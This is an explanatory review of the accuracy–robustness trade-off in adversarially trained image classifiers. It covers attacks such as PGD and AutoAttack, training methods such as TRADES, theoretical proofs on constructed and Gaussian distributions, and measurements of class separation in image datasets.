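# Is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness necessary for image classifiers? The theory, the experiments and the evidence from self-supervised pretraining

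## What is measured, and four senses in which a trade-off could be necessary

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Networks trained in the usual way do well on ordinary photographs but badly on adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly to fool them. A person often can't see the difference. Adversarial training, which means training on freshly altered images, makes networks fairly resistant to these changes, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported an early case in which an architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images was 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. People disagree about whether that loss is avoidable, partly because they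 measure different things and use "necessary" in different senses.

### Accuracy and budgets

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Measuring robustness also requires a limit on how far an attacker may change the image. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, and the perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

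RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), sets the usual perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, while the ℓ2 budget is less settled, with both 2 and 3 in use. Results under different norms aren't directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

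Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a large network, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation an attack finds. This is an upper bound on the ideal value, because a better attack might cause more errors. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, but Croce and colleagues note that these are often far below the true value.

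### Attacks, weak and strong

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would make the prediction worse.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the harmful direction.
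4. Clip any number that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and check the label.

In symbols, with $L$ the loss, $y$ the true label and $\Pi$ the clipping, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Attacks with more steps usually fool the classifier on more images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

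PGD can also fail badly, and then the network looks robust when it isn't. One cause is the loss that attackers usually maximise, the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. If $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to move in. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying the network's raw scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. This kind of failure is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found a form of it in seven of nine defences from one leading conference.

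Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. The first two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 points. One model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0% under all four attacks.

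Inflated robust accuracy matters for the trade-off because a model that combines it with high clean accuracy looks like a counterexample. One CIFAR-10 model in the same evaluation had 92.82% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have been a remarkable combination in 2020, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 26.93%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed adding a second, "dummy" output for each class, training the network to assign adversarial examples to it, and translating dummy answers back to the real class at test time. AutoAttack targets only the true class's score, so it tends to push images into the matching dummy class, which is then translated back to the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacked the true class and its dummy together,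 and the measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this type fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. A claim to have avoided the trade-off therefore needs to be tested with an attack designed for the defence, at least when the defence is unusual.

### Two ways to train for robustness

Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

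The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each batch of images. The objective has no separate term for clean images, so it rewards clean accuracy only to the extent that this accuracy also lowers the loss on attacked images.

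TRADES, by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes the balance explicit. It starts from an identity. An image counts as a robust error either because the classifier gets the clean version wrong or because the clean version is right but lies within ε of the decision boundary. So robust error equals clean error plus "boundary error", and the loss has a term for each:

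$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} KL\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\right).$$

The cross-entropy term penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability on the clean image. The KL term measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the attacker perturbs the image, and it doesn't depend on the correct label. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy on clean images. Setting β = 0 gives normal training. As β grows very large, the best solution approaches a network that gives the same output for every image.

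In their CIFAR-10 experiment, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points (91.31% to 87.01%) and raised robust accuracy by 18 points (26.53% to 44.68%). Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but added only 6 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range. The robust figures come from 20-step PGD, so they are probably somewhat too high. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that TRADES can itself mask gradients at some settings of β, batch size and learning rate.

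The experiment shows only that clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises for one method, on one network and one training set. Another method or more data could still give higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

### Common corruptions

Noise, blur, fog and compression also change images, but nobody picks them to fool a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 such corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images, and they discourage training on the same corruptions. The usual score is mean corruption error. For each corruption, a network's error rates are added up over the five severities and divided by the same total for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The score is the average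 of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100.

Corruption robustness concerns average performance, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. A classifier can be right under nearly every random speckle pattern and still be wrong under the one pattern that PGD finds. Good results on ImageNet-C are therefore not evidence of robust accuracy under attack. Heavy fog alters an image far more than a change of 8/255 per pixel value, so the visible size of a change is not a reliable measure of how hard the image is to classify. Corruption robustness can improve together with clean accuracy: ResNet-50, a newer network, has lower clean error than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%) and lower mean corruption error (76.7 against 100). Much of that gain comes from better classification overall, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra errors corruption adds,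 relative to AlexNet's, had hardly changed.

### Pretraining with and without labels

When they can, most people now build a classifier by pretraining an encoder on a large collection of images and then adapting it to the task. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a vector of features. In supervised pretraining it learns to predict human labels, while in self-supervised pretraining the targets come from the images themselves. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey, sorts current self-supervised methods into contrastive, non-contrastive and masked ones. It places self-distillation in the non-contrastive group, whereas *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a separate family.

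Contrastive learning, as in SimCLR, trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered views of one image (cropped or recoloured, say) and different vectors to views of different images. Self-distillation, as in BYOL and DINO, trains a network to match what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs for another view of the same image, without contrasting different images. Masked reconstruction, as in masked autoencoders (MAE), hides a large share of the image and trains the network to fill in the missing parts.

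*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of pretrained models, uses both of the common ways to turn an encoder into a classifier. A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its output, while full fine-tuning trains the encoder too. Because a linear probe uses the features learned in pretraining unchanged, its robustness mostly reflects pretraining. Fine-tuning can make the encoder more or less robust, so the robustness of a fine-tuned model reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning.

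### Three claims that are often run together

The claim that robustness and accuracy conflict might mean that normal training gives brittle models. This is well established. For example, a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained normally fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under a one-step attack. The claim might instead mean that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which is also true of nearly all published models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the average loss at 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the benchmark, compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. Or the claim might mean that no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

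The claim that no classifier can be both accurate and robust doesn't follow from the other two. It covers every possible function from images to labels, including functions that nobody knows how to find, so failed attempts to build such a classifier can't prove it. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that small changes to an image don't fool people, which is some reason to doubt the claim for photographs. The comparison is loose, though, because no attacker can compute gradients through a person. Even if the claim is false, adversarial training may always reduce accuracy.

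### Four senses of "necessary"

In the strictest sense, a trade-off is necessary when the data distribution allows no function to achieve both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes has perfect clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker can move any point into a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both. More data or a better training method can't remove this trade-off. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the general theorem as a claim that such distributions exist. The proofs, which began with one by Tsipras and colleagues, establish a conflict for some distributions but leave open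 whether photographs are among them.

The answer also depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no accurate classifier can be robust at that budget. The question is more interesting for budgets like 8/255, which researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same.

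Limited samples could also force a trade-off. An accurate and robust function may exist, but the training set may be too small for training to find it. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues that, for some simple models, robustness requires a training set larger by an amount polynomial in the number of input dimensions. If limited samples are the obstacle, more images should reduce the trade-off. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data because such data improves both clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that limited samples account for at least part of the trade-off.

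A trade-off could also come from the model class, meaning the set of functions that a given architecture can represent. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted one fixed class for every image, even though the same networks were accurate when trained normally. Larger networks did much better. A linear probe is also a narrow model class, so if it can't be both accurate and robust, that may only mean that no linear function of those particular features can be.

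Finally, the trade-off may come from the training method. A function that is both accurate and robust exists, the architecture can represent it and the data are sufficient to identify it, but training doesn't find it because of the objective or the optimiser. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* called the tension between the clean and robust objectives unnecessary and attributed it to the requirement that an image and its adversarial version get the same class. The attack by Yu and colleagues undermines the evidence for the paper's proposed solution but doesn't refute this explanation.

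Any of the four explanations, or a mixture of them, could account for a drop from 95.2% to 87.3%. Telling them apart takes a proof or an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Pretraining can supply information from additional images and a different starting point for training. If the architecture is fixed and the whole network is fine-tuned, pretraining doesn't change the distribution of test images or the set of functions that the network can represent. Any clean accuracy that it recovers at equal robust accuracy was therefore lost because of limited samples or the training method.

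## Proofs that accuracy and robustness conflict on some data distributions

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a data distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 numerical features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is only weakly correlated with y, because it is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

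With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when noise shifts it by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average therefore has a clean accuracy of 99.87%, compared with 95% for one that predicts x₁.

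Suppose an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06, so it can change every feature by up to that amount. This is tiny compared with the noise in each weak feature, but the attacker can subtract 0.06y from all of them at once. The mean of the average then moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The classifier that uses x₁ stays 95% accurate, because x₁ is always 1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

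### The theorem and its proof

Tsipras and colleagues prove that for budgets of at least 2η,

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the cap is also 95%, and the classifier that predicts from x₁ reaches it.

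The proof uses the fact that attacked inputs from one class can look the same as clean inputs from the other. Suppose y = +1 and x₁ = +1, and the attacker has shifted the weak features so that they look like those of class −1. Clean inputs have the same distribution when y = −1 and x₁ happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so whenever it is right about one it is wrong about the other. Attacked inputs like this make up a share p of the attacked data, while the clean inputs they match make up only 1 − p of the clean data. Each point of clean error can therefore allow up to p/(1−p) points of robust accuracy. The remaining attacked inputs, where x₁ was wrong to begin with, match common clean inputs, so classifying them correctly lowers clean accuracy even more per point of robust accuracy.

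The theorem holds for any classifier and any amount of training data. The original proof begins with an arbitrary classifier, and Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, restates the theorem for every estimator. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, wrongly describe it as a result about linear classifiers, which would leave open whether it applies to deep networks. They may have confused it with another theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which covers linear support vector machines on the same distribution, with η at least 4/√d. Normal training gives these classifiers more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, and adversarial training makes both accuracies p.

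### Clean error, boundary error and the width of the stripes

TRADES is based on the identity that robust error is clean error plus boundary error. The averaging classifier's robust error is almost all boundary error (99.7%, with 0.1% clean error), whereas the classifier that reads x₁ has 5% clean error and no boundary error. But the identity holds for every classifier on every distribution, so it doesn't imply that lowering one term must raise the other. To show that, Zhang and colleagues constructed a specific distribution, the line of alternating stripes, each ε wide.

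Whether accuracy and robustness conflict here depends on the width of the stripes. Suppose that each is w wide instead. A classifier that follows the stripes is vulnerable at points within ε of a border, so its robust accuracy is about 1 − 2ε/w (for w above 2ε). Giving a stripe the label of its neighbours would misclassify the whole stripe, a length of w, but would remove its two borders, which make a length of 4ε vulnerable. Once w exceeds 4ε, this relabelling lowers robust accuracy, and the classifier that follows the stripes has both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. At w = 5ε its robust accuracy is only about 60%, but no other classifier does better, so low robust accuracy doesn't by itself imply a trade-off.

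### Gaussian classes

Stripes and a single reliable feature are contrived. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found exact answers for a more standard case, two bell-shaped clouds of points. Class +1 is a Gaussian centred at μ, class −1 is a Gaussian centred at −μ, both have variance 1 in every direction, and a share π of the data belongs to class +1. Against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget ε smaller than the length of μ, the most robust classifier is

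$$\hat y(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left( x^\top \mu \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \right).$$

Setting ε = 0 gives the classifier with the best clean accuracy. The attacker in effect moves each centre a distance ε towards the other, so the best response is to classify as if the centres were in those new positions.

If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero. The factor in front of $x^\top\mu$ then changes no decision, so the same classifier maximizes both clean and robust accuracy. If class +1 is rarer, the base rates count for more because the evidence is weaker, and the boundary moves towards the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues plot the case ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. By their formulas, going from the most accurate classifier to the most robust one lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2%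 to 81.4%. Clean accuracy on the rare class falls from 62% to 35%.

These limits also apply to deep networks. Dobriban and colleagues show that for any classifier there is a linear one that is at least as accurate and at least as robust. Their proof uses the fact that, of all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it is expanded to include every point within ε of it. A flat boundary therefore exposes the fewest points to attack.

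Equal class sizes, as in CIFAR-10, remove this trade-off only under narrow conditions, one of which is that there are just two classes. Dobriban and colleagues show that with three Gaussians in a row, it can be more robust never to predict the middle class, even when the classes are equally common. With centres at −2, 0 and 2 and ε = 0.5, a classifier with its boundaries halfway between the centres has 78.8% clean and 58.9% robust accuracy, while one that never predicts the middle class has 65.1% and 62.2%.

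Whether accuracy and robustness conflict also depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the best linear classifier for two Gaussians moves every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε and gives no weight to coordinates smaller than ε. The classifier with the best clean accuracy uses every coordinate, so the two classifiers usually differ even when the classes are equally common. The weak features in the earlier example have means of 0.03, so they are useless to a robust classifier when ε is 0.03 or more.

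Unequal noise has a similar effect. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the most robust linear classifier for two Gaussian classes with any shared covariance Σ. Its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − εz*), where z* is the direction that helps the attacker most. Unless z* is parallel to μ, they differ in direction from the most accurate weights, Σ⁻¹μ. The paper also proves that no nonlinear classifier is more robust.

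### Linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and robustness for linear regression. The target is $\langle x, \theta_0\rangle$ plus noise, the model predicts $\langle x, \theta\rangle$, and error is the squared difference. An attacker who can change x by at most ε in ℓ2 norm can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖, so large coefficients make the model vulnerable. The models with the best trade-offs shrink the true coefficients to θ = θ₀/(1+γ), where γ increases as robustness gets more weight.

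Shrinking the coefficients slightly from θ₀ always improves robustness, because the clean error is at its minimum at θ₀ and barely rises, while the attacker's power falls in proportion to the shrinkage. With noise of 1, a normalised length of 1 for θ₀ and an attack budget of 0.5, the true coefficients have a clean error of 1.00 and a robust error of 2.05. Shrinking them by about half raises the clean error to 1.23 and lowers the robust error to 1.76. This trade-off remains even with unlimited data and computing power.

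The conflict that Javanmard and colleagues found doesn't carry over to classification accuracy, though, because it concerns the size of the predictions. A linear classifier outputs only the sign of $\langle x, \theta\rangle$, which doesn't change when θ is halved. An image classifier's accuracy likewise depends only on which label scores highest.

### Concentration of measure

Other proofs start from concentration of measure, a geometric property of high-dimensional spaces. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a bound that applies to any region covering half of a sphere. If the sphere has radius 1 and 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, all but about one in seven million of its points lie within 0.1 of that region. If the region is the set of points that a classifier assigns to other classes, almost every point has an adversarial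 example close by.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on data with a known solution. The two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

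They also proved that if a classifier has accuracy a on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest mistake is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(a)/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.14 at 99.9%. The limit rises with accuracy, so higher accuracy allows greater robustness here. A classifier that puts its boundary at radius 1.15 makes no mistakes and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. A simple network with quadratic units found such a solution with unlimited training points, but not with a million. When Gilmer and colleagues started that network at a perfect solution, training lowered the average loss but introduced adversarial examples. The training objective caused this failure, since the distribution allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

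Dohmatob's "strong no free lunch" theorem generalises the argument. It assumes that each class k satisfies a transport inequality with a constant σₖ, which means roughly that the class is a single smooth cloud whose standard deviation is at most σₖ in every direction. For a classifier with error rate e on that class, the critical ℓ2 budget is

$$\sigma_k \sqrt{2\ln(1/e)},$$

and beyond it robust accuracy on the class falls towards zero at least as fast as a Gaussian tail. An error rate of 5% gives a critical budget of 2.45σₖ.

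Photographs don't fit this assumption at the usual budgets. For the theorem to apply to CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, σₖ would have to be below about 0.2. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.22, so the average brightness of ship photographs, for example, would need a standard deviation of less than 1/255. Real photographs vary far more than that. With a realistic σₖ, the theorem applies only to budgets large enough to change the picture visibly.

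Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version, in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √n. This version doesn't hold for every classifier. One counterexample is a classifier on a standard Gaussian class in 3,072 dimensions that errs only where the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which is 1% of the class. The critical budget under the formula is about 0.055. Even at twice that budget, the attacker can move the first coordinate by only 0.11, which raises the error to about 1.3%.

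Shafahi and colleagues treat images more directly, as points in a cube with one axis per pixel value. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the class fills the cube evenly. If the classifier assigns the class at most half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

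$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.5, the formula is negative, and so guarantees nothing, once U exceeds about 15. Real image classes are far denser than that, because almost every point of the cube looks like random static. Even a class that used 90% of the range of each pixel value would have a U of at least 10¹⁴⁰, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 7. The formula also applies to ℓ∞ budgets, but at 8/255 it is negative for every possible U.

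Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data, the norm and the budget, and they note that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. They also show that high dimension alone doesn't cause the limits on robustness. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions but leaves those limits unchanged, as long as the budget grows in proportion to the norm of the image vector. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged MNIST digits with nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 against 3,136), with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

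Even where their assumptions hold, these theorems put a limit on robust accuracy but don't show that standard accuracy causes that limit. Tsipras and colleagues add that a bound on all classifiers can't explain why adversarially trained networks are so much more robust than normally trained ones.

### What the proofs can show about photographs

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict on a data distribution they constructed. This refutes the claim that enough data and a flexible enough network will always give both. Bunzel goes further and cites the theorem as showing that the trade-off is inherent, not a result of poor training. That is true of the constructed distribution, but for photographs Tsipras and colleagues say only that the conflict may be inevitable.

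The example applies to images only if they contain many weak features with independent noise, because averaging works only if the noise cancels. If every pair of weak features in the example had a correlation of just 0.01 given the label, the average of all 10,000 would have a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.01, and its sign would be right only 62% of the time. The classifier based on x₁ would then be nearly as accurate as any other on clean data, and the trade-off would almost disappear. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which counts against treating them as the model's weak features, although a network might compute less correlated features from them.

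The size of the loss is also assumed. It is about five percentage points in the example because the reliable feature was set to be right 95% of the time. For photographs, the corresponding number would be the accuracy of the best classifier that relies only on patterns the attacker can't reverse. These theorems don't establish that number, but if it is close to 100%, a classifier could be robust with almost no loss of accuracy.

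Tsipras and colleagues looked for the mechanism in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Normal training gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the digit, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain predictive strength. As they added pixels to normal training, starting with the most predictive, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. So the mechanism occurs in real images, at least for linear classifiers, which can only take a weighted sum of pixel values.

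Morris and colleagues prove a limit on this conflict for two classes with smooth, overlapping densities. The most robust classifier's decision boundary lies within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or proportional to √ε if that boundary has corners. On any one such distribution, the conflict therefore shrinks as ε does. But the constant of proportionality depends on the distribution and typically grows with the number of dimensions, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the conflict is small at ε = 8/255.

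The Tsipras theorem also requires attacked inputs from one class to look exactly like genuine inputs from the other. For photographs, this would mean that changing each pixel value in a picture of a cat by up to 8/255 could produce an image indistinguishable from an unaltered picture of a dog. That can't happen if images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart.

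## Proofs that both are attainable on separated classes, and measurements of image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if the classes are far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They call classes r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart in the norm that limits the attacker.

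Their classifier measures how far an input x is from each class and picks the nearest one:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\left(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\right), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f_i(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all inputs that can occur in class i, and the distance to a class is the distance to its closest input. An unperturbed input from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. By the triangle inequality, moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r. It stays less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so g still outputs y. Clean and robust accuracy are therefore both 100% at any perturbation budget below r.

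Dividing by r does not change any decision, but it makes the smoothness of f explicit. The Lipschitz constant of f, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves, is at most 1/r.

This theorem doesn't apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes aren't separated. The noise in the weak features is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, so any input that can occur in one class can also occur in the other.

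Separation also explains how two classifiers can have the same clean accuracy and very different robustness. No unperturbed image falls in the gap between classes, so how a classifier labels the gap affects its robust accuracy but not its clean accuracy. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes a classifier that has the best possible clean accuracy and labels the gap so that no equally accurate classifier is more robust everywhere.

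### Distances between images in four datasets

To see whether real images are separated, Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes drawn from ImageNet). For each image, they found the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The theorem requires the smallest of these distances to exceed 2ε. They also repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

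| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance exceeds 2ε. The ε used for Restricted ImageNet is about a third of the usual 4/255, but the images would also be separated at 4/255.

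These figures leave out a few bad training images. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is plainly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed these three images out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images are very noisy. Exact duplicates with different labels limit clean accuracy as much as robust accuracy, since no classifier can get both copies right. A mislabelled near-duplicate creates a small trade-off, because a classifier can memorise both labels but can't be robust on both images. But a handful of such images can't explain a loss of several percentage points.

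A bigger problem is that the datasets are finite samples, while the theorem covers every image that could occur. The smallest distance in a sample can fall but not rise as more images are added. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the whole distribution requires the samples to be representative.

ℓ∞ separation is also easy to satisfy in a sample. Two CIFAR-10 images need to differ a lot in only one of their 3,072 numbers, and two unrelated photographs nearly always do. Even with random labels, MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with different labels were more than 2ε apart. So a perfectly robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled images too, although nobody could predict random labels on new images.

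The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off is certain on that distribution. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 sampled points, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart, while 2ε is 0.12. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured therefore can't establish their conclusion that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". The distances do show that the images in these benchmarks don't themselves force a trade-off.

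### The lowest possible robust error on a set of images

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, computed the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given set of images from two classes:

1. Find all pairs of images, one from each class, that are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can turn both into the same image, such as their midpoint, so a classifier can be right about only one of them.
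2. Match up as many of these pairs as possible without using any image twice.
3. Count one unavoidable error for each matched pair.

With k images in each class and m matched pairs, the robust error is at least m/(2k). Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves exactly this error. Their proof uses optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

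They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, where the classes were cats and horses. For ℓ∞ attacks, the lowest possible robust error was almost always zero until the budget ε reached 0.5, at which point the attacker can turn every image the same grey. A classifier with no robust errors also has no clean errors, so these images allow both accuracy and robustness.

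The bound rises above zero once the ℓ2 budget is large enough, but adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap widened with the budget. On the CIFAR-10 pair, adversarial training stopped converging at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST. Yet reducing the best possible classifier to guessing takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the networks' failure on CIFAR-10 isn't due to the classes being closer together.

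With more than two classes, the calculation has to consider larger groups of images as well as pairs. If an attacker can turn three equally frequent images from three classes into the same image, a classifier can be right a third of the time at best. If the attacker can do this with any two of the images but not all three, a classifier that randomises its answers can be right half the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the calculation to such cases in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, and found a much larger gap between adversarially trained networks and the optimum than with two classes.

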